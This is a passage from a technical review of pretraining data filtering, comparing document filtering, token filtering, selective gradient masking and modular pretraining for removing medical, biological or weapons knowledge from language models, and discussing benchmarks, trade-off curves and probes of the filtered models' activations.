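Document filtering has so much less effect partly because medical words are scattered across the corpus. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents. Their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. More than half of all documents therefore stayed in the training data despite containing some medical text.

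The measurement may also account for some of the difference. Rathi and Radford calculated the medical loss on medical tokens alone, and token filtering prevents the model from being trained to predict exactly those tokens. A model that never had to predict the word "catheter" will give it a very low probability, whatever else it has learned about hospitals. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that measuring loss favours loss masking for this reason, so they also used examinations and free answers. The two kinds of filtering differed much less on the examinations than in the loss-based figures of 30 and 7,000.

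Filtering has to start early to have its full effect. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that loss masking was about ten times less effective by this measure when it began 40% of the way through training.

### Why the gap grows with size

The slowdown was larger for larger models, with both document and token filtering. The reason lies in the slopes of the two curves. Over the range that Rathi and Radford tested, loss follows a power law in compute. Write it as a·C^(−α) for unfiltered models and b·C^(−β) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio gives:

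slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) · C_f^(1 − β/α)

On medical text, the filtered models improve more slowly, so β is smaller than α and the slowdown rises with compute. Made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Let a and b both be 4, α be 0.1 and β be 0.05, and measure compute in arbitrary units:

| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute for the filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
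| 100 | 2.52 | 3.18 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 100 | 100 |

The filtered model in the second row is better at medicine than the one in the first, but it is further behind its unfiltered baseline, probably because larger models in such a series also train on more text. The unfiltered model therefore sees more medical text, while the filtered model sees more indirect evidence and more of the medical text that the filter missed, and learns less from them.

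A newer experiment makes the growth look less certain for document filtering. *DETER*, from November 2026, includes models with medicine filtered out at four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. For these models Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions and subtracted the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
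|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 |

The difference grows with model size under token filtering but stays about the same under document filtering. The increase at the largest size overstates the token-filtering trend, because that model had 20% of its tokens filtered and the others had 15%.

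A constant difference in loss can still produce a growing slowdown, so it doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford. In the made-up example, the two losses differ by 0.65 at 100 units of compute, and the slowdown is 10. If they still differed by 0.65 at 10,000 units, the slowdown would be about 31, because each further improvement takes more compute at lower losses. So "filtering works better at scale" can mean that the filtered model falls further behind in loss, or only that the same difference in loss would take more compute to make up. For document filtering, there is better evidence for the second meaning.

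These curves may not hold for the largest commercial models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of the risks of models that anyone can download, also leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example.

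### Weapons-related text at Anthropic

Anthropic, a commercial developer, has published one comparison of this kind. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, using the same number of examples for both models in a pair. They describe the size of the models only as "medium".

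On questions from WMDP, the wider test to which WMDP-Bio belongs, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a reduction of 33%, counting only the part of the score above chance:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.33

The fall of 2.9 points is larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, but it leaves two-thirds of the baseline's margin over guessing. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of the margin on the full WMDP-Bio test, 47% on the 868 harder questions and all of it on the cloze test. The form of the test matters at least as much as the choice of filter. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and did not adjust for guesswork, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may not be knowledge of weapons. Their baseline was also not far above chance, and a stronger one would have made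 a better test.

They chose a fairly cautious setting, which showed no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless abilities. They also found that a classifier's score on labelled examples can be a poor guide to how well it filters. Their most accurate classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, reached an F1 of 0.96 on documents that language models had written for the purpose. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

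### What a low score says about the representations

A model trained to refuse or forget may answer wrongly only because that training suppressed the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had no such training before these tests. They failed whether or not they were shown answer options, and practice with the format didn't help, so the simplest explanation is that they lack the facts.

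The case is less clear for loss masking, because a model that still receives "insulin" in its input could have a useful activation for the word but fail to write it in an answer. Rathi and Radford mention this possibility, and removal is meant to rule it out.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the model changes inside. Suppose further training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.20 while another option stays at 0.50. The model gets the question wrong both times, although its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.0 to 1.6. *DETER* uses loss on answers because small models' accuracy often stays near chance and can miss such changes.

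A model can also score higher without knowing more. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write false versions of biology papers, then added them to the annealing data, hoping to reduce their filtered models' knowledge further. The filtered models' scores often went up. The false papers are unlikely to have taught the models correct facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of biology, which helped them guess. A difference of a few points between two filtered models therefore doesn't show which has more of the forget domain in its representations.

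A wrong answer can still show some knowledge of the subject. Asked whether lung cancer is curable, the document-filtered medical model listed its types as "lung cancer, lung cancer, and lung cancer", but a few sentences later it correctly named chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments. Its weights still connect those words with cancer, even though the model can't tell one kind from another. Scoring answers only as right or wrong misses such connections. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could look for them directly, since there had been little research on what ignorance looks like inside a network.

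## Which neighbouring abilities does the model lose?

A filter for dangerous biology also removes text that would have taught the model harmless things. A virology paper may explain how laboratories copy DNA or how immune cells recognise a protein, and the model loses those explanations along with the information about the virus. Part of the loss comes from removing whole documents, because half the text in the documents that Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged was non-medical.

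Even a perfect filter would weaken some neighbouring abilities, because related subjects share facts. For example, text about bacteria helps a model predict text about antibiotics. Subjects can also share features inside the network. If the same features help predict text about both virology and cell biology, filtering out the virology leaves the model with less training in computing them.

The filtered model may improve on subjects far from the forget domain, such as history or law. Researchers usually train the filtered model and the baseline on the same number of tokens, so other text replaces what the filter removed. The filtered model therefore trains on slightly more text about these subjects than the baseline. These gains can offset losses close to the forget domain in an average over all retained subjects.

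### Reading the trade-off curve

To compare filters, researchers plot each model as a point, with its loss on the retain domain along the horizontal axis and its loss on the forget domain up the vertical axis. The best place to be is the top left, where the model predicts retained text well and forget-domain text badly. Four made-up models show how to compare points:

| Model | Retain loss | Forget loss |
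|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| Filter A | 2.52 | 3.20 |
| Filter B | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| Filter C | 2.60 | 3.60 |

Filter A is better than B because it does the same damage to the forget domain with less loss of general ability. C is also better than B because it does more damage to the forget domain with the same loss of general ability. A developer can't choose between A and C from the plot alone, because the choice depends on how much general ability they will give up for a more thorough removal.

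Retraining a model at different filter thresholds gives points that form a curve. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better whatever the developer's priorities are.

Some plots instead follow a single model through training. Both losses start high, so the path begins at the top right and moves left and down. A half-trained model has a high forget loss because it is still bad at everything.

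### General benchmarks

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on four standard benchmarks, with these results (in per cent):

| Benchmark | Baseline | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuation of a scene) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
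| Average | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The weakly filtered model has a higher average than the baseline, but nearly all of the difference comes from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model finishes stories. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused this gain, and the strong filter produced no similar improvement. Some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs, so a change of about one point in the average is weak evidence of harm or benefit.

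The 1.7-point fall on MMLU under the strong filter could come entirely from the four of the 57 subjects that are close to the forget domain: virology, medical genetics, high-school biology and college biology. If every subject counted equally, a fall of 24 points in each of these four would account for the whole change. A fall that large would take a score of 49% down to chance. The MMLU total alone doesn't show whether this happened.

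The classifier stage seems to preserve some of this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the other combinations of filters. The two models whose annealing data went through the word list alone both scored 43.2% on MMLU, while the two whose annealing data also went through the classifier scored 43.9% and 44.8%. For the weak filter, the researchers replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

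They also split MMLU to look for losses in subjects close to the filtered material. One part has the 53 subjects unrelated to the filter, and the other has high-school and college biology, which they describe as relevant but benign. They report no apparent loss of abilities outside biology, but caution that removing so much data could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

### Medicine and biology

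Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine but keep biology, so worse results on biology would be an early sign of unintended damage. They trained 521-million-parameter models after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the data, using document filtering for some models and token filtering for others. They then measured the models' loss on medical papers and biology preprints.

Throughout this range, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology for any given loss on medicine. One would expect this if the non-medical half of a flagged document helps a model learn biology.

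The size of the advantage is less certain because the researchers removed off-topic words from the test texts using the same labelling method that supplied their token classifier's training labels. If that method wrongly labels a biological term as medical, the filter may learn to remove the term from the training data, and the biology test may omit it too. The test would then miss some of the damage that token filtering does.

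The evidence on more distant subjects comes from a different experiment, which used the 1.8-billion-parameter models and a single threshold. On multiple-choice questions, the token-filtered models did slightly worse than the baseline in biology and about the same in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects. The document-filtered model did about as well as the token-filtered models on these subjects, but it retained more medical knowledge. Distant subjects can still suffer at some settings, since the most aggressive token filters also made smaller models worse at non-medical text.

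Part of the loss in biology occurs because the filter classifies human physiology, immunology and virology as medicine. Biology courses also teach these subjects, so a lower biology score can mean that the filter worked as intended.

### Selective gradient masking

A filter has to keep or remove each piece of text. Another option is to train on everything but control which weights learn from the domain to be forgotten, then delete those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this with selective gradient masking, a refinement of an earlier method called gradient routing.

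Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and hidden units, which process each position separately. In their largest model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for the forget domain. Training then depends on the label of the text:

1. Text labelled as forget domain runs through the whole model. The program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction of change for every weight, and sets it to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights change.
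2. Text confidently labelled as retain domain runs through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. All other text, including forget-domain text that the classifier missed, trains the whole model in the usual way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In the third step, a biology article that the labelling missed can change any weight, including those outside the reserved part. By then, though, the reserved part has learned from labelled biology and responds strongly to biological text. Weights that contribute more to a prediction tend to receive larger changes, so much of what the model learns from the missed article also goes into the reserved part, an effect researchers call absorption.

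Shilov and colleagues tested it on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Even without masking, Spanish text produced larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the others, while English text produced smaller ones. Both languages produced changes of similar size in the unreserved weights.

They also measured how much Spanish was left after the deletion. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens:

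leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

If a filter missed the same text, leakage would be 100%, because the model would learn from all of it normally. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English, while biology shares many with medicine.

### Biology on Wikipedia

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A weak filter removed articles whose main topic was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

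They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could match the result with 5% of the compute, a 20-fold compute slowdown. A negative penalty means the model did better than the baseline.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

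The weak filter kept every article classed as medicine, chemistry or environment, yet the model got worse at those subjects. This is fairly direct evidence that they depend on biology. However, each article had only one label, so some of the removed articles must have covered both biology and one of those subjects.

The strict filter brought little benefit. It raised the penalty on biology by one point and left the model about as good at medicine and chemistry as a baseline trained with a third of the compute. The model improved at culture, geography and history because more of its training was on those subjects. Tests on those subjects alone would make the strict filter look harmless.

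Gradient masking removed the most biology, with a slowdown of about 100-fold. It made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did, and it slowed learning of general subjects by about 5% (the paper's text also gives 6%). Shilov and colleagues still find that masking offers the better trade-off, because at any given loss on neighbouring subjects the masked model has a higher loss on biology. That comparison uses the weakly filtered model from an earlier point in its training, when it was worse at everything. When both runs finish, choosing masking over the weak filter means accepting a 38% penalty on medicine and chemistry instead of 7%, in order to raise the slowdown on biology from 20-fold to 100-fold. That could be worthwhile for a dangerous subject but would make little sense for a harmless one.

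Removing military topics, with history, biography and transport as the neighbours, gave similar results. Masking again gave a higher forget loss at any given retain loss, and the finished model was again somewhat worse at retained subjects than the filtered ones.

In principle, masking also gives the developer two models, one from before the deletion, which trusted users could have, and one from after it. But with the standard settings, the model learned biology badly even before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn from the labelled text. A looser version reserved more hidden units and let biology text change some shared weights too. Its penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. It was therefore better at biology before the deletion, but the removal was less thorough than with the standard settings.

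### Modular pretraining

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several forget domains at once. The method adds small modules to each layer, one for each domain, alongside a large core that is always active. Virology text runs through both the core and the virology module. Training on it always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updates the core only half the time. General text sometimes runs with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

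After training, the developer can switch each module on or off. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They report each model's compute ratio, the share of the baseline's training needed to reach that model's loss. On general text, the filtered models had a ratio of 0.99, so they performed almost as well as the baseline. The modular model did nearly as well as the filtered models there and matched them on the removed and retained domains.

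The two methods differed when half the training data had no labels. On the removed domains, the ratio was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with modular training (lower is better). A filter has to treat unlabelled virology as general text, while the modular model may absorb some of it into the virology module. Roland and colleagues haven't yet tested that explanation directly.

They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology in the training data and removing the other three domains. As the filtered models grew, they fell further behind the baseline on the removed domains but stayed close to it on general text and virology. The proposed reason is that small models improve at any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which they can learn from other text, while larger baselines learn more that is specific to the subject.

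This is good evidence that a filter can spare distant subjects as models grow, at least up to 5 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence about close neighbours, because the score for general text averages over web pages, computer code and scientific papers. A loss in immunology after removing virology would hardly change that score. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate unwanted abilities from wanted ones when the two overlap heavily.

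### Finding losses near the boundary

Suppose immunology makes up 1% of the retained test text and the model's loss on it rises by 0.5. That increase is large for anyone who wants help with immunology, but it raises the average loss by only 0.005. If the loss on everything else fell by 0.006, the average would improve. A small rise in average loss is therefore least reassuring when the filter is broad, the neighbouring subject is a small part of the test, and the freed compute was used to train the model on something else.

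Scoring subjects separately, in order of their distance from the forget domain, helps show why a model's scores dropped. For a biosecurity filter, the order could be immunology and vaccine production, general cell biology, chemistry, then law. If scores drop more in the closest subjects than in distant ones, the filter is probably the cause. If they drop equally in all subjects, the model may have trained on less varied text. A comparison model trained with the same amount of text removed at random would help distinguish these explanations.

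These tests need enough questions to distinguish a real loss from chance. On a 400-question test, a model that gets about half right has a standard error of 2.5 points. A difference of less than about seven points between two such models could be chance, although comparing their answers question by question reduces the uncertainty. Training each model more than once would show how much scores vary when the filter stays the same.

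Losses on single words can reveal damage that an average over a whole subject hides. Shilov and colleagues plotted the losses on individual biology tokens and found that masking made many tokens moderately harder to predict, rather than a few almost impossible to predict. The same plot for medical text would show whether its 38% penalty is spread across many words or falls on a few terms that doctors need.

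Researchers also have to decide whether each question tests the filtered subject or a neighbouring one. O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two parts and left virology and medical genetics out of both, because those subjects overlap with the biosecurity test. This keeps the two scores easy to interpret, but a model could lose all its harmless knowledge of virology, such as how a flu vaccine works, without lowering either score.

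## Can the removed category still be read from the activations?

Exam scores and losses measure only a model's outputs, so Rathi and Radford used linear probes to test whether their medicine-filtered models still distinguish medical text internally. Hardly anyone else has published probes of language models trained on filtered data, so most of the direct evidence comes from two of their experiments.

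### Medical and non-medical tokens

In the first experiment, Rathi and Radford trained probes to classify single tokens as medical or non-medical from the activations of each of their models, filtered and unfiltered, at every size. They tried every layer and trained the probes on 2.05 million labelled tokens, a quarter of the data used to train the classifier that had filtered the corpus.

The filtered models did only slightly worse than the baseline. Token filtering cost the small models some accuracy, but the gap closed as the models grew. (The scores appear only in a chart, without exact figures.)

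Larger filtered models caught up with the baseline at separating medical tokens from other tokens, even though the earlier results showed them falling further behind it at predicting medical text. The probe must therefore be using something other than the knowledge a model needs to predict medical text.

### Neurology and infectious disease

The second experiment tested for finer distinctions. Rathi and Radford took text from the neurology and infectious disease sections of medRxiv, a site where researchers post medical papers before a journal has reviewed them. Their definition of medicine covered both subjects, so the filters should have removed both. They fitted probes to the 61-million-parameter models only. (They describe the probe as classifying tokens in the main text and documents in the chart caption.)

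All the models were about equally good at telling neurology or infectious disease text from non-medical text. The token-filtered models were much worse than the baseline at telling the two subjects apart, and also worse than the document-filtered model. The document-filtered model had more opportunity to learn the difference because many of its training documents still contained some medical text. The low scores under token filtering are more notable because the filters kept text about public health and epidemiology, which should have taught every model something about infectious disease.

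Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models have learned to distinguish tokens they trained on from tokens they didn't. If so, a token-filtered model's activations would indicate that medicine is unfamiliar but contain little of the structure within medicine.

The main weakness of this evidence is the size of the models. In the first experiment, token filtering did less damage to larger models. It could also have less effect on whether larger models distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest ones, so their training data also included about 30 times as many medical tokens that the classifier had missed. Repeating the second probe on the largest models would show whether they had learned the difference from those tokens.

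### How unfamiliarity can pass for a category

A made-up example shows how a probe can find a category that the model never learned. Suppose activations have two coordinates. Training has made h₁ large for every word the model has learned to predict, and h₂ separates law from cooking. Medical words never had this training, so they all remain at the same point. A probe fitted to the first four words below might arrive at z = 4 − 4h₁:

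| Word | Subject | Activation (h₁, h₂) | z | p(medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contract | law | (2, 1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| oven | cooking | (2, −1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| epilepsy | neurology | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |
| measles | infectious disease | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |
| quoin | building | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |

The probe classifies the first four words correctly and with high confidence. But "epilepsy" and "measles" have the same activation, so no probe could separate neurology from infectious disease. If "quoin" (the cornerstone of a building) also never occurred in training, the probe classifies it as medical too, because h₁ encodes only whether the model has trained on a word.

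In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) found that very small models could hardly tell apart nouns they had never seen in training. The models had 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters and were trained on artificial sentences about made-up objects, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Cacioli compared the activations for different nouns by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Two trained nouns had an average similarity of 0.728, a trained noun and a new one 0.821, and two new nouns about 0.999.

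The cause was the embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the embeddings of trained ones, the similarity fell to 0.735. Embeddings start out random, so one might expect untrained ones to differ from each other. But his models use the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, and every prediction changes the vectors of all the tokens that did not come next. In plain gradient descent, with learning rate η and final activation h, the change for such a token v is:

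change = −η · p(v) · h

Tokens that sometimes come next also get changes in the opposite direction, which differ from token to token. Tokens that never come next get only the changes described above, which are nearly the same for all of them. This probably explains why the new nouns ended up close together.

Medical words are less uniform in a real model. Tokenizers split long words into pieces, many of which also occur in ordinary words, and words like "cold" and "virus" have non-medical meanings. Medical text would therefore differ from a filtered model's training data to varying degrees.

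Some evidence suggests that large models' activations reflect what they trained on. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to separate texts from before and after a cut-off date. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.78, meaning that it had a 78% chance of scoring a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing would get 50%. A classifier that used only the text did substantially worse. As a second control, the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels.

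But texts from after the cut-off date also cover newer events. Dai and colleagues also tested another model, Tulu 3, by comparing conversations from its later training with similar ones that its developers had held out, and the probes reached at most 0.605. Models apparently contain only a weak trace of whether they trained on a particular text. Filtering out a whole subject is more like the split by date, because the content is unfamiliar as well as the text.

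### Teaching the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford also tested whether models can act on the difference between medical and other text. They further trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chatbots to refuse health questions in a single sentence and answer other requests normally. The other requests came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, which they chose because its wording resembles that of the health questions. They removed any medical requests from it. They repeated the training with three random seeds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals among the answers to new questions.

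The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse more often in general.

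In a second version, the models learned to produce one special token instead of a refusal sentence. Token removal again did much better than the baseline, loss masking did about as well as the baseline, and document filtering did slightly worse. But the document-filtered model refused fewer ordinary requests than before, so its earlier failure depended partly on the form of the refusal.

The order of the three filtered models fits the idea that unfamiliarity helps a model refuse. Removal keeps medical words out of the input, which should make them least familiar to that model. With loss masking, the model reads these words throughout training, and with document filtering it also learns to predict many of them.

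The baseline's behaviour is harder to explain. It had trained on medicine, so it couldn't identify health questions by their unfamiliarity, yet unlike the document-filtered model, it didn't refuse ordinary requests. It could presumably recognise a health question because it knew the subject. The document-filtered model could have done the same if it still distinguished branches of medicine, as its 61-million-parameter counterpart did. A probe can apparently find a distinction that a model doesn't readily learn to act on.

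The higher refusal rate after token removal may also have a simpler cause. The baseline can answer health questions well, and its chat training taught it to do so, so refusal training has to override that behaviour. A model that can't answer health questions well may be easier to train to refuse them, even if it recognises them no better. Researchers could check this by training both models to begin every health answer with a fixed word and then answer as usual, which would not require either model to stop answering.

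If the signal is unfamiliarity, it allows only coarse control. If a developer filtered out both virology and the chemistry of explosives, both subjects would be unfamiliar to the model. It could learn to refuse questions about either, but it would have difficulty refusing one and discussing the other. Rathi and Radford draw the same conclusion from their second probe.

### Could the probe have learned medicine from its labels?

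The first probe may have learned from its labels which words are medical. If the 2.05 million tokens were evenly balanced, like the full set, about a million of its training tokens were labelled medical.

Even when activations are random, a linear probe can memorise arbitrary labels for about twice as many points as each activation has coordinates. Activations have 448 coordinates in the 61-million-parameter models and 2,048 in the largest, so a probe could memorise labels for roughly 900 and 4,100 words respectively. A few hundred common words make up a large share of most text, so memorising even 900 would help the probe label text correctly.

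The gap between the filtered models and the baseline closes with scale, but this could be only because wider activations make it easier for a probe to learn a word list, whatever the model has learned. Probing an untrained network of each size would show how much of the improvement comes from width. Rathi and Radford report neither this control nor one that assigns random labels to words.

The second experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. There too, a probe could memorise lists of neurology and infectious disease words, but it did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the baseline. A probe that relied entirely on memorised words should have done about equally well on both. The argument would be stronger if the paper reported how many labelled examples this probe used, since memorising takes many.

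Testing a probe on words absent from its training would address the problem directly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a strict version of this test. It uses an artificial language built from grammar rules, some of which are deleted from a model's later training data. The probe learns to identify a grammatical symbol using only sequences that follow the kept rules, and is then tested on sequences that use a deleted rule for the same symbol. It can succeed only if the model represents the symbol in the same way under both rules.

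For medicine, researchers could leave neurology out of the probe's training data and then test the probe on neurology. Success would show that the probe wasn't relying on a memorised list of neurology words, but a probe that detected unfamiliar text would also succeed. Researchers would therefore need to test it on unfamiliar non-medical text too, like "quoin" in the example. If it classified such text as medical, it would be detecting unfamiliarity.

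Tests of this kind can separate trained networks from untrained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes to an image model's activations for scenes drawn in one style and tested them on scenes in another. The correlations between the probes' predictions and the true properties of the scenes were 0.38 and 0.53, depending on which style the probes were fitted to. For randomly initialised networks, they were 0.07 and 0.10.

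### Medical settings without medical words

The words around a medical term can also reveal the subject. After "the participants received 20 mg of", the next word is probably a drug, and a model can learn this kind of sentence from text about agriculture or chemistry. Token filtering also removes some of the neighbouring words, but the wider context often remains.

The choice of texts may have made the probe's task easier. About three-quarters of the labelled data came in equal shares from academic and literary collections, including PubMed, medRxiv, arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. Most of the medical tokens probably came from PubMed and medRxiv. A probe could do quite well by recognising the style of a medical paper, although it would still have to find the non-medical words within it.

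This explanation fits both probe experiments about as well as unfamiliarity does. Words like "participants" and "dose" distinguish a clinical paper from a novel, but they occur in both neurology and infectious disease papers. Distinguishing those two fields requires some learned information about the medical terms themselves, which the token-filtered models lacked.

Contextual clues don't explain why token removal doubled the refusal rate, because the baseline could use the same clues. The refusal experiment is therefore better evidence for unfamiliarity than the two probes are, unless the baseline refused less often because refusing meant forgoing an answer it could have given.

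Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the texts. They could replace "epilepsy" in a clinical sentence with an ordinary word and see whether the probe still classifies that position as medical. They could also put "epilepsy" into a neutral sentence, such as a list of words to spell. Rathi and Radford report neither test, and they don't report a words-only classifier like the one Dai and colleagues used.

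Such a baseline can change how we interpret a probe's score. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted linear probes to the raw pixels of simple computer-generated images, with no neural network involved. On one collection of 3D scenes, the probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the scenes' properties. A similar score on a network's activations would therefore be little evidence of what the network had learned.

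### Words that a model reads but never predicts

A model trained with loss masking still takes medical words as input, so it may form useful activations for them without learning to predict them. If a probe succeeds on such a model, it might therefore be detecting medical knowledge that the model can't express in its output.

Dai and colleagues propose a way to measure this kind of knowledge. At each layer, they compare the next-token losses of three predictors: one that uses only how common each token is, a linear probe on the activation, and the model's own output weights applied to the same activation.

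decodable information = loss from frequencies − loss of the probe

used information = loss from frequencies − loss with the model's output weights

Suppose the three losses for medical tokens are 9, 5 and 8. The decodable information is then 9 − 5 = 4 and the used information is only 9 − 8 = 1, so most of what the activation contains doesn't reach the output at that layer. Training can change one quantity with little change in the other. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, some kinds of reinforcement learning lowered the used information by as much as 0.83, while the decodable information never changed by more than about 0.10. If loss masking only hides medical knowledge, the difference between decodable and used information for medical tokens should be larger in a masked model than in a model trained with removal. Nobody seems to have made this comparison on filtered models.

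An experiment on chess suggests that leaving words visible in the input matters less than one might expect. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small language models on records of games but masked the loss on every reply to a check, an attack on the king that the player must deal with immediately. The replies stayed in the input, as medical words do under loss masking. In positions with at least two legal replies, the masked model's top choice among them was the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for chance.

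They then trained models only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models' top legal choice matched the move played in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for fully trained models. So even without any examples of check in the input, the models came almost as close to full training. However, a reply to check uses the same moves as the rest of a chess game, whereas much medical vocabulary rarely occurs outside medicine. The result shows that other data can make up for missing examples when the words are familiar.

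Marosi and Antal also examined the activations of their masked models and found eight directions that carry information about which squares the opponent attacks. Replacing the components along these directions with their averages removed 50–64% of the models' preference for moving the king to safe squares. The models therefore represented attacked squares and used that information, although they had never trained on a reply to check. They could learn it from the rest of the game, because a king may never move to an attacked square. For their other probes, Marosi and Antal also ran an identical probe on a random network, a control missing from the medical experiments.

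### The models that nobody has probed

The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are well suited to probing because they share one architecture. Quirke and colleagues used one of them to trace the influence of training text, but no published study seems to have compared the models' activations using probes or sparse autoencoders. Research outside language is a little further along. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a probe reached 45.1% accuracy on a class that an image classifier had never trained on, compared with 98.2% for the original classifier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that protein models trained without viral data are worse at predicting the results of experiments on viral proteins.

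Sparse autoencoders would be particularly useful because they don't need labels for medicine or virology, so they can't learn the category from the labels. Rathi and Radford found both broad and narrow medical features in Google's unfiltered Gemma model. If a filtered model only marks a subject as unfamiliar, an autoencoder trained on its activations should find a few broad features for the subject and hardly any narrow ones. The broad features should also respond to unfamiliar text on other subjects. If the autoencoder instead finds narrow features for particular viruses or laboratory methods, the model has learned part of the subject's structure despite the filter.

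## Do biological models trained without viruses still encode them?

Protein and genome language models train on biological sequences written as strings of letters. Each letter in a protein sequence stands for one of 20 common amino acids, while DNA is written with only four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that a genome model such as Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. A protein model such as ESM-2 learns to fill in hidden letters. These models are useful for studying what filtering removes because biological sequences can be labeled more cleanly by organism than text can by topic. Sequence databases record which organism each sequence came from, whereas topics such as medicine and biology have no exact boundary. A developer can therefore remove all viral sequences, or only those from one family of viruses, without relying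 on a classifier to guess what each document covers.

Even a filter that makes no labelling errors can miss a good deal of indirect evidence about viruses, because viral and non-viral sequences overlap. Some viruses leave copies of their genes in their hosts' DNA, which the hosts pass on to their offspring, and many viral proteins are related to proteins in ordinary cells. The database lists these copies and related proteins under the host or the cell, so the filter keeps them.

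### Evo 2 and viral mutations

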